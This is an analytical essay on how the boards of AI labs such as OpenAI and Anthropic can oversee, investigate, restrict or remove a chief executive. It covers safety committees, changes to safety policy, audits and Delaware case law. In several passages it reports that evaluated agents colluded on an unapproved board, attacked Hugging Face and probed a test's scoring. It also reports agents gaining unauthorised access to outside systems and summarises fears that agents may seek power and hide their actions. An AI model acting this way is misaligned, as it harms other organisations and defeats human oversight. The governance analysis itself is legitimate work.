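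Those dates would show what needs fixing. If the directors knew about the server crash and let the evaluations resume on 7 July, they misjudged the danger, and the committee may need more technical expertise. If they didn't know, the committee needs faster reports from staff, not more expertise.

However honest he was, Altman couldn't have told the directors about the attack while it was happening, because the company didn't know that its agents were responsible. A board that fully trusted its chief executive would have been just as poorly informed that weekend. But the directors could have known about the suspicious activity and the crash, which both came before the attack.

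The importance of those warnings is easy to see in hindsight, but servers crash for many reasons and most strange test results turn out to be harmless. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so OpenAI's management was not uniquely careless. But one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". After several incidents, the staff had less excuse for treating the next one as routine, and the SSC had more reason to ask to be told about every incident.

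### Risks before a release

The SSC's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. The important decisions were whether to stop an evaluation in June and whether to restart the evaluations in July.

Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September, expects much larger risks inside the labs. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he argues that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make the next improvement faster. He thinks six months of this could advance algorithms more than the industry has in nearly a decade.

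Christiano also worries that companies reward their agents for getting results, which could teach the agents to seek power, escape human control and hide what they have done. He puts the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He describes these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thinks full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years.

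If Christiano is roughly right, the most dangerous use of a model could happen on the lab's own computers, months before any customer sees it. Directors who reject his forecast still have to account for the Hugging Face incident, in which agents harmed another company during a test.

The SSC has a good argument that it can already stop a training run or an evaluation, because paragraph 9 of the memorandum covers model "development" as well as deployment. The company could reply that halting a release is the strongest measure paragraph 11 gives the committee. The Foundation should settle the question in its contract with the company before a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars depends on the answer.

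Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes models doing large-scale research entirely on their own. Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of judging it significantly riskier, even if staff started using it earlier. Later Risk Reports must also discuss whether decisions to use such models internally still look reasonable, but by then a model could have been doing research for months.

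Management has strong reasons not to delay internal use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors that having AI improve itself is central to its business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals without it. A director who proposes keeping a model from the company's own researchers may therefore meet more resistance than one who proposes delaying a product.

Part-time directors can't approve every experiment, but they could insist on voting at a few points before release:

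- when the company starts a training run much larger than any before it
- when a new model first gets broad access to internal systems
- when the company wants to restart work that it stopped because of a safety incident

If restarts had needed the SSC's approval, OpenAI would have had to explain the server crash to the directors before resuming its evaluations on 7 July. The directors would also have voted on restarting the company's largest training run on 28 August. Waiting for these votes could waste money on idle computers and delay safety research that needs the new model. A committee that can meet within a day would keep most of these delays short.

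### Weakening a rule instead of breaking it

A chief executive who finds a safety rule inconvenient can propose changing it. If the board agrees, a later investigator will find that the company followed its policy. Directors who distrust management therefore have to review changes to the rules as closely as they review safety tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest known change to a lab's safety rules when it dropped its promise to pause if it lacked the necessary safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company was to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

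Anthropic now commits to delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model but can't make a strong argument that its own is safe. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Under the policy, Anthropic may also pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

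Anthropic explained its reasons in the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

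Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a more commercial reason, telling TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a director also defended the change, writing that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

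Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the promise openly. A pause by the most careful lab could leave less careful ones in the lead, and the company was probably right that a rule it expected to break would be of little use. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would. The new promise is also harder for a director to check, because it depends on what management believes about competitors' unreleased models.

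Amodei and the board approved the rewrite unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of the TIME report. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, so the trustees have no veto. The policy also has no procedure for directors to propose a stricter rule, though a board with final authority over the company could presumably impose one.

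The trustees gained their right to request outside reviews in an April 2026 revision, so not every change has weakened the policy. But the company published four more versions in the five months after the rewrite, and directors can easily miss a smaller weakening among so many changes.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had since defined the abilities that would require the fourth level. Anthropic didn't clearly mention dropping the promise in its main list of past policy versions, but it did in a marked-up copy of the policy.

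That same month, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that they didn't significantly affect the overall risk. This may well be correct, but a board that receives such a proposal just before a release should ask whether the model could have met the old standard.

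### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB-53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The Preparedness Framework remained in force. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and lists several differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to the critics |
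|---|---|---|
| Critical abilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges risks and safeguards | No such responsibility |
| Models in internal use | Covered | Mostly limited to models released outside the company |

These omissions don't necessarily mean that OpenAI is less committed to the stronger promises, though the critics infer that they do. A company has good reason to promise less in a document that regulators can enforce, and OpenAI can leave the wider promises in its voluntary framework. Anthropic also has a separate legal compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

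Regulators have different powers over OpenAI's two safety frameworks. OpenAI risks penalties under SB-53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework. If it breaks a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as its promise to stop developing a Critical model, California may have to rely on other law, and the directors become the main people who can enforce that promise.

Not For Private Gain doesn't name who approved the new framework. The SSC oversees OpenAI's safety processes and has the right to approve its safety actions, so the company should have needed the committee's consent. If management treated the new framework as legal paperwork and never asked, the committee should find out now, because OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. As of early September, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite promising to review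 it at least once a year, so the document still didn't mention the SSC's power to stop a release.

The board could require that the rules in force when a model's training starts apply until its release. Management could propose weaker rules only for later models, when it would have less to gain from the change. Stricter rules should take effect at once because they may be needed quickly, as when OpenAI needed new safeguards for Astra within weeks. The directors should decide for themselves whether a change weakens a rule, after comparing the old and new wording and asking the safety staff which planned models would have failed the old test.

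## Independent investigations and outside audits

Directors can learn what management may do in future by comparing an old safety rule with its replacement. But if they suspect the chief executive has already misled them, they need someone who doesn't work for him to establish what happened.

### How a board investigates its own chief executive

The board begins by passing a resolution that sets up a special committee of directors with no stake in the outcome. The resolution should give the committee a budget, the power to hire its own lawyers and experts, and access to any record or employee. It should also give the committee sole power to end the inquiry. Otherwise, a chief executive could get friends on the board to close it once it became uncomfortable.

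Which directors qualify depends on what the committee is investigating. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano don't also sit on the company's board, and the page treats the rest as conflicted. In an inquiry into a false safety report, who handled the report matters more than who sits on both boards. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so the investigators would probably need him as a witness. Christiano joined in September 2026 and could judge anything that happened before then. At Anthropic, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan make up the committee on safety and risk, so they would have the same problem as Kolter, and Reed Hastings would be a better choice.

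Friendship and shared institutions can disqualify a director too. In the *Oracle* derivative case of 2003, the software company's board asked two Stanford professors to investigate alleged insider trading by several of its leaders, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison. The professors recommended dropping the claims. They had no financial stake in the result, but Delaware's Court of Chancery refused because one of the accused also taught at Stanford and others had given the university money or considered it. AI safety is a small field in which many experts have worked together, so a board that applied this test strictly would have few technical people to choose from.

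The committee's law firm should not earn much from the company or hope to. Corporate Compliance Insights advises limiting in-house staff's role in collecting data and considering whether they should sit in on interviews with colleagues. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client sets the aims of the work and the lawyers are responsible for the means. The lawyers have to keep the client informed but don't have to let it take part. At a lab, the lawyers will still need an engineer to find and explain the test logs. If the board has no technical staff of its own, the committee can borrow someone from a team that had no part in the disputed release.

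The committee needs to save records quickly because forming it openly, as Delaware law encourages, alerts anyone who wants to delete messages. It can have an outside firm copy the logs, mailboxes and chat channels on the day the board passes the resolution, and it can order everyone involved to keep their personal messages. The order should also cover the accusers, since Sutskever sent his 2023 memo by disappearing email.

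The investigation should be limited to questions the lawyers can answer from records. "Is the chief executive honest?" is too broad. For each disputed statement, the lawyers should establish what he told the directors, what was true at the time, what he knew, and who else knew it. The board can then tell a mistake from a deception, and can also identify cases in which each sentence was accurate but the directors came away with a false impression.

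Interviews usually go best if the lawyers see people one at a time and interview the chief executive only after reading the documents. American lawyers normally begin by warning each employee that they don't represent that employee and that their client may pass on what the employee tells them. This makes some people cautious. OpenAI's (2024) policy on raising concerns prohibited retaliation against people who take part in a review of concerns "under this Policy". That might not cover an inquiry that starts with the directors' own suspicions, so the board's resolution should also prohibit retaliation against people who take part in the inquiry.

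Before the committee reaches a conclusion, the chief executive should see the allegations and the main documents, and have time to answer in writing. This is fair to him, and he may produce a record that the lawyers missed. If his answer is false, the directors have a precise statement to check against the logs, which is much better than relying on people's conflicting memories of a phone call.

The committee should decide what it will publish at the start, before it knows whom the findings will embarrass. Companies can legitimately withhold their lawyers' analysis, since publishing it may allow opponents in a lawsuit to demand the papers behind it, but the committee could still publish a factual account. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

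A listed company's financial auditor can make it harder to close an inquiry too early. According to WilmerHale's *Internal Investigations Require Thoughtful Auditor Engagement* (2025), an auditor may refuse to sign off on a public filing until satisfied that an appropriate investigation of possible illegal acts is under way. Anthropic now needs an auditor's sign-off every year. But because the auditor is concerned with illegal acts, it might not withhold sign-off over a misleading safety briefing that broke no law.

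### WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board investigated Altman after dismissing and reinstating him. According to OpenAI, a special committee of the new board, led by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, three weeks after the dismissal. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. They briefed the committee several times, and Fortune (2024) reported the outcome on 8 March 2024.

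The review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. It also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision, a finding Taylor later cited against Toner. WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

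The review found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal, so the review did not find that the dismissal was wrong.

The committee recommended that the board endorse its November decision to rehire Altman and Greg Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both. Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI also announced three new directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline and more board committees.

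OpenAI released only a summary. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers submitted a report, but OpenAI's statement mentions only briefings, so the lawyers may have delivered their full findings orally. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, the list of witnesses or the questions the committee asked the lawyers to answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the lawyers compared Altman's statements about safety approvals with the records.

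### What the summary leaves open

The summary deals mainly with the old directors' motives, and only lightly with whether their complaints were true.

| Question | What OpenAI's summary provides |
|---|---|
| Why did the directors dismiss Altman? | A loss of trust, not concern about product safety |
| Did their public statement give their real reasons? | Yes, it was accurate |
| Did Altman give them false information about safety approvals for GPT-4? | No specific finding |
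| Did he fail to tell them about Microsoft's test in India? | No mention of the test |
| Did he mislead Mira Murati about the review of GPT-4 Turbo? | No mention of the episode |
| Can the current directors rely on his safety reports? | An expression of full confidence, with no account of how they checked |

WilmerHale's finding about the board's public statement helps the former directors more than OpenAI's defenders usually acknowledge. The statement accused Altman of not being consistently candid, and WilmerHale concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirms that the directors dismissed him for the reason they gave. It doesn't establish that he had been less than candid, because the directors could have been sincere but mistaken.

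The facts of the test in India would have been good ones for the review to settle in public, because the test left records at two companies. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, noted in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had at first denied the test. Microsoft reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee's whistleblowing report and press scrutiny. Investigators could have established when Altman learned of the test and when, if ever, he told the directors.

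Toner and McCauley both gave evidence to WilmerHale, but Toner still says the directors couldn't trust what Altman told them about safety processes. In an article in *The Economist*, quoted by TIME (2024), she and McCauley argued more broadly that without external oversight, self-regulation by AI companies "will end up unenforceable". According to OODA Loop, Toner had already called in a TED talk for outside audits and for AI companies to report incidents much as happens after plane crashes.

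Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. This claim is broader than the finding they quoted to support it, which was about why the old directors acted. Whether Altman's reports on safety were accurate, and whether inaccurate ones were grounds for dismissal, are separate questions. Taylor and Summers added that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming". They had worked closely with him, so this is real evidence. But the old directors complained that they had often learned what he left out only by accident, and a director can't notice such omissions just by talking to him.

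Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, rightly accuses Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man, since the old board had complained about candour and never claimed an immediate safety emergency. He also argues that because OpenAI never denied that trust had broken down, Altman's actions must have contributed to the breakdown. This is plausible, but the summary doesn't assign blame, and a breakdown in trust can have causes on both sides.

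Altman's account also fits the summary. He testified in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Two and a half years after the dismissal, the best public evidence on what he told people about safety reviews came from Musk's lawsuit rather than OpenAI's investigation.

The review had some good features. An outside firm conducted it, many witnesses cooperated, and Altman was not a director while it was under way. But he was chief executive throughout, so his subordinates were answering questions about someone who would probably still be their boss afterward. The committee's leaders had also joined the board as part of the settlement that brought him back. To find that he should go, they would have had to undo that settlement, which had just saved the company.

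If the old directors had commissioned such an inquiry in October 2023, they would have known by the new year which of Sutskever's claims were true. Witnesses in the Musk trial accused the directors of following bad legal advice, but experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the likelier cause. An inquiry might have leaked, and Altman might have rallied the staff against it, but the staff would have found it harder to revolt over a request for documents than over a dismissal.

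### Internal audit

Special inquiries are expensive and accusatory, so a board can't hold one for every release. The routine alternative is internal audit, in which employees check whether the rest of the company follows its own procedures and report to a board committee instead of to the managers whose work they check.

An internal auditor at a lab might check whether staff followed one rule, such as a requirement to test the final version of a model before release. The auditor would find out which record should show this, examine that record for several releases, and write down any gaps. The responsible manager would get a deadline for fixing each gap. The auditor would then return to see whether the fix worked, because a manager can easily agree with a criticism and do nothing.

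A board could assign internal audit to the staff who sample its safety reports, but the work is broader. Internal auditors can also examine who may change a test log, how quickly directors learn of incidents, and whether employment contracts discourage warnings. In 2024, after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, Altman said of their terms on taking back employees' equity, "I did not know this was happening and I should have" (Fortune, 2024). If that is true, an auditor who had read the standard exit papers could have told him and the board years earlier.

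Auditors can also check the chief executive's outside interests. OpenAI's audit committee reviews potential conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the company for a briefing on this work and for the audit committee's records, out of concern that he might be using OpenAI to raise the value of companies he had a stake in. SiliconANGLE reports that he owned about a third of Helion Energy, a nuclear start-up that is due to supply power to OpenAI's data centres. An internal auditor with no expertise in AI could establish who negotiated such a deal and whether Altman stayed out of it.

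The safety work is harder to audit. Someone trained in accounts can confirm that a test took place, but may not notice that it was too easy. A lab would need to add researchers to the audit team, and they would be checking former colleagues they might want to work with again. The committee, rather than the chief executive, should therefore appoint the head of internal audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. Otherwise, the auditors would not be independent of management.

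### Outside evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts like OpenAI's embedded assessors. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that it will admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will take Amodei's other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does too.

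Embedded evaluators can notice things a visiting auditor would miss, such as a team that has stopped running an inconvenient test. They usually understand AI better than the directors do. For a distrustful board, their main weakness is that they work under an agreement with the company, yet they are most useful to the directors when management would rather keep quiet.

OpenAI's terms give Apollo Research's staff only four months at the company, so management could remove an evaluator it disliked by not renewing the arrangement, without having to dismiss it. An organisation that hopes to return has some reason to avoid offending management, even if nobody threatens it.

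The SSC could fix much of this by becoming a party to the agreements. It could require its consent before OpenAI chooses, drops or declines to renew an evaluator, and receive every finding unredacted, at the same time as management. Confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold a model's weaknesses from the public, but not from the directors who decide whether to release it. The committee should also meet the evaluators alone and ask what they wanted to see but couldn't.

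Anthropic already has part of such an arrangement. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its choice of outside reviewer for a Risk Report, so management can't answer their doubts by hiring a friendly expert. Anthropic could easily give the trustees the same right over its choice of embedded evaluators.

### The METR and Redwood reports

In late August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, published reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked and were less focused on stealing the answers.

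An outsider could not have worked this out from Hugging Face's side of the attack, because judging why the agents acted requires their messages and some record of their reasoning. OpenAI held that material, so the investigators depended on the company for access. OpenAI deserves credit for giving access to critics who could embarrass it, as their findings did.

The inquiry still shows how much depends on what investigators examine. METR's report covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. A board that distrusted its chief executive would also want to know who decided in June that the evaluation could continue, who approved the restart in July, and what each of them told Altman and the SSC.

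Engineers investigating a technical failure and lawyers investigating management need different skills and records, so the SSC might have to commission two inquiries into one incident. The SSC should be the client for both, because if management were the client, it could agree to a thorough study of the software but exclude its own decisions.

### Duties to hire an auditor

American law requires a listed company to have a committee of independent directors appoint its financial auditor, set the auditor's fee and oversee its work. The auditor reports directly to that committee. Management can't dismiss the auditor, and officers who mislead it break the law. These rules apply to Anthropic's accounts now that its shares trade on Nasdaq, but not to its safety tests.

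On safety, the labs have mostly made promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A chief executive who ended an audit under it would break a public promise but not the law. The executive might face political consequences, particularly as Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but that depends on Trump's interest in it.

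A board can apply the rules for financial auditors to safety without waiting for a stronger law. It would give a committee of outside directors the sole power to appoint, pay and dismiss the safety auditor, and require the auditor to report to that committee before management sees a draft. At OpenAI, the natural choice is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Anthropic's committee on safety and risk could do the same job, with a copy of each report going to the trustees.

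The directors would also have to decide what the auditor will check. An auditor can test whether staff completed a required evaluation before release, but can hardly test compliance with a rule that says management "may consider" a pause. Before hiring anyone, the committee should review the safety framework with the prospective auditor, mark each rule that would be impossible to break, and ask management to rewrite it.

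## Restricting or removing the chief executive

After an inquiry or audit, the directors have to decide how much power the chief executive should keep. They can ask him for promises, take away particular powers, or suspend or dismiss him. The first two measures are easier to defend, but they leave someone the board distrusts in charge of most of the company.

### Measures short of removal

The mildest step is to get written commitments from the chief executive, such as sending the directors every dissent from a safety review and reporting any serious incident within a day. If he breaks one, the directors can point to a specific breach rather than a general lack of candour.

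A chief executive can agree to such a list and then do very little. That happened at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain whose board had a long dispute with its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. The dispute ended in court with Laster's *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026). In August 2024, the outside directors gave Demoulas a list of simple governance changes. He sounded positive about those on budgets and capital spending, but none of them happened. When a director asked him to bring the company's "Head Merchant" to a board meeting, Demoulas replied that he was the head merchant. The directors then named four executives he could bring, and he brought none of them. Each undertaking at a lab should therefore have a deadline, and someone other than the chief executive should confirm that it has been met.

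The chief executive should also give the undertaking to the whole board. According to the *New Yorker* report that thezvi quotes, Altman once told Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that he would step down if they both asked him to. All three men confirmed this, though Brockman called it informal. The other directors were alarmed when they found out, because Altman had in effect chosen his own shadow board. The pact didn't help in 2023, because Sutskever wanted Altman to go and Brockman didn't.

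A later contract can also undo a promise. Before Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, he asked Altman to preserve a clause in OpenAI's charter about merging with and assisting other AI projects, and Altman agreed. Amodei says he then found that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block any merger, and that Altman denied this until Amodei read the provision aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange, and Amodei now runs a competitor. A board can avoid such disputes by having its own lawyer compare major contracts with the chief executive's promises.

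A chair from outside management can control the board's agenda. OpenAI already has one, and Anthropic's directors could ask Reed Hastings to take over from Daniela Amodei. The chief executive can still work around the chair by calling directors one at a time, as Altman did when he wanted Toner to leave OpenAI's board. In March 2025, Market Basket's directors replaced their chair, an ally of chief executive Arthur T. Demoulas, with one of their own. Demoulas responded with a tirade, and the directors left the meeting thinking he would never change.

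Heads of safety and security can speak more freely if only the board can dismiss them, but a chief executive can still make their work so unpleasant that they resign. Allegro, a Texas software company, hired a chief operating officer because its investors were worried about how its founder, Eldon Klaassen, was managing it. The officer left after ten months, citing difficulty working with Klaassen, according to *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (Jacobs, 2014). A chief executive can also underfund the safety team, so the directors should approve the team's budget.

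Protecting the two heads does not protect their staff. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) covered reports that OpenAI had dismissed safety experts, and quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". The accusation doesn't establish why anyone lost their job, but a board committee that reviewed such dismissals would know the reasons.

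The board can also take away the chief executive's authority over releases, which protects the public more directly. OpenAI's board could transfer Altman's decision to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Anthropic's board could transfer the decision that Dario Amodei shares with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Either chief executive could still pressure the new decision-makers by signing a contract promising a customer the model by a certain date. He could also call a new model an update, or have staff use it widely inside the company without releasing it. The board would have to define "release" broadly and approve any contract that depends on one.

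Suspension with pay keeps the chief executive away from records and witnesses during an inquiry, without deciding whether he did anything wrong. Market Basket's board suspended Demoulas in May 2025, along with his main lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law. But he and two of the lieutenants got temporary phones to stay in touch, and those two lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally employees, although the company had barred them. Demoulas also paid a publicist who ran a campaign against the board. The campaign's website published the directors' contact details, and the directors received death threats.

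A lab's board would need to cut off a suspended chief executive's access to models, test logs and internal chat at the same moment it told him about the suspension. It should be slower to suspend his allies. A grocery chain can replace executives within weeks, but a lab's board that suspended five popular researchers could start the revolt it was trying to avoid.

### Votes, notice and deception

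In Delaware, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting with a quorum can normally dismiss the chief executive. On a seven-member board like Anthropic's, four votes are always enough. If only five directors attend, three votes are usually enough, but the other four directors could reverse the decision at the next meeting.

Directors don't usually have to prove misconduct to remove a chief executive. Market Basket's bylaws let the board dismiss its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, without cause, and it did so in September 2025. A contract may entitle a chief executive dismissed this way to a large payment, but not to keep the job.

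If the chief executive sues, the court will normally apply the business judgment rule. The judge presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and then asks only whether their decision was rational. To overcome that presumption, Demoulas had to prove that at least two of the three directors had been careless, had a conflict of interest or had acted in bad faith. He couldn't, although the judge, Laster, accepted that he ran the business well. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) concludes that strong results don't protect a chief executive from removal, and that these cases often depend on whether the board followed a good process.

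A court can also uphold a board's decision that rests on fairly thin evidence. The directors suspended Demoulas partly because two people told them his lieutenants were preparing a walkout. One was his nephew, an executive who didn't name his sources, and the other was a retired executive who had heard the same thing. One director admitted he had not tried to verify the reports. Laster still found the decision rational. A Delaware judge might also have accepted Sutskever's second-hand memo as sufficient evidence, but it would not have persuaded OpenAI's employees.

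Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they generally can't remove him from a Delaware company's board, because that power belongs to the stockholders. If OpenAI's commercial board dismissed Altman, he would remain a director until the Foundation removed him, and he also sits on the Foundation's board. Dario Amodei, if dismissed, would keep his seat on Anthropic's board as long as the founders' votes supported him. Either man could still attend meetings and inspect records, as John Schnatter did after losing his job at Papa John's.

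The *Klaassen* case shows how much warning the board must give a chief executive who is also a director. Klaassen founded Allegro in 1984. Investors put in $40 million in late 2007 and early 2008. The company then missed its forecasts, including one for 2010, when it projected revenue of $85 million and took in less than $35 million. The investors' directors were also frustrated that Klaassen couldn't give the board accurate information.

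By mid-October 2012, the other four directors had agreed to replace Klaassen with Raymond Hood, one of the four, at the next regular meeting. They held two calls to prepare and had a law firm draft the resolution. They didn't warn Klaassen because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the company's bank accounts, intellectual property and employees. On 1 November, the day of the meeting, Hood emailed Klaassen to ask whether the company's general counsel could attend, falsely saying it was to discuss the investors' shares. The directors wanted the general counsel there to carry out the dismissal. All four voted for the dismissal, and Klaassen abstained.

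Klaassen sued seven months later and lost. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors aren't entitled to notice of a regular meeting or its agenda. They must get notice of a special meeting, but the four directors' earlier calls didn't require notice because the four took no official action until 1 November.

The court also wrote that Delaware judges "do not approve the use of deception" in running a company, but it didn't decide whether the false email was serious enough to undo the dismissal. It held that deception would make the dismissal voidable, meaning it would stand unless a court set it aside, rather than void, meaning it never had any legal effect. A court can refuse to set aside a voidable decision if the person complaining has accepted it. The court held that Klaassen had accepted his removal, whatever he privately thought, because he had helped Hood settle in, negotiated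 a consulting contract for himself and joined the committee that dealt with Hood's pay.

Laster applied the same distinction between silence and lying in the Market Basket case. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery upholds CEO termination under the business judgment rule* explains that directors may keep quiet about what they plan to raise at a regular meeting, but that a false statement or misleading half-truth can make the resulting decision voidable. ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* adds that the lie must have induced a director to attend. The firm calls such a decision void, but *Klaassen*, the higher authority, treats it as voidable.

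If Altman or Amodei asked before a regular meeting whether the board was going to discuss his job, the directors would be safest declining to answer, because saying "no" could give him grounds to sue. The directors should also tell the whole board what they have learned and leave time to discuss it, because a majority that decides everything in private and treats the meeting as a formality risks a separate legal challenge. At Market Basket, the three directors formed a committee that excluded the chief executive's remaining ally on the board. Laster allowed it because they had rational grounds to think the ally would tell the chief executive what he heard.

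The rule against deception also applies to a chief executive who is trying to come back. The software company QLess had dismissed Alex Bäcker as chief executive, but he regained control with his father's vote when the two briefly had a 2–1 majority on the board. *Delaware high court agrees proof of director deception is enough* (Reynolds, 2021) reports that the courts undid this because Bäcker had deceived another director, even though he had broken no technical rule. The Delaware Supreme Court (2021) found no clear error in the trial judge's finding of deception. The rule wouldn't have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because Altman came back by winning over the staff and investors, which is legal.

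### Why a lawful removal can fail

Market Basket's owners had seen an earlier removal of Demoulas fail. A different board dismissed him in June 2014 after one family member switched sides and gave Demoulas's cousins a majority of the shares. Most employees walked out, customers stayed away and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. Within about two months, the cousins agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his sisters for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

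Staff are even more powerful at an AI lab because they can leave together and do the same work elsewhere. Their threat to leave doesn't always mean they trust the chief executive. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that before Altman's dismissal in 2023, some OpenAI employees had complaints about him but approached directors warily because they feared what would happen if he found out. Employees like these may sign a letter supporting the chief executive because they expect him to win, so the number of signatures can overstate how many staff trust him.

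Employees also own shares, and at a listed company such as Anthropic they can watch the price fall on the day of the announcement. According to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026), Nvidia's shares were down nearly 12% in early trading when Huang, its founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and they had fallen by as much as 19% in less than a week. Some of the 19% fall came before he left, so his departure didn't cause all of it. An Anthropic employee whose savings were mostly in company stock would still have a strong reason to want a quick settlement.

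Investors can add to the pressure even without votes. A lab needs money and computing power for its next model, and a few large companies supply much of both. If a cloud company merely said it was reviewing the next contract, the directors would have to wonder whether the lab could still serve its customers in six months. Microsoft went further in 2023 by offering jobs to OpenAI's whole staff.

The board's chosen successor may also refuse. A candidate who sees staff threatening to leave has good reason to fear that the job could disappear within a week, and staff are more likely to leave if no credible successor appears. The first day or two therefore matter a great deal, and a determined chief executive will use them to contest the removal. After his dismissal, Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and he says his phone records show more than twelve hours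 of calls a day.

### What preparation changes

Market Basket's directors knew what had happened in 2014, so they prepared much more carefully in 2025. Before suspending Demoulas, they hired a law firm and three public relations firms and drafted letters and press statements. During the suspension, several executives ran the company together while the lawyers interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees. The lawyers concluded in a 36-page report that Demoulas wasn't credible, had refused reasonable requests from the board, and had condoned, and probably organised, a plan for another walkout. The directors tried mediation, dismissed him when it failed, and made the chief financial officer interim chief executive. Laster found in April 2026 that the company was performing well.

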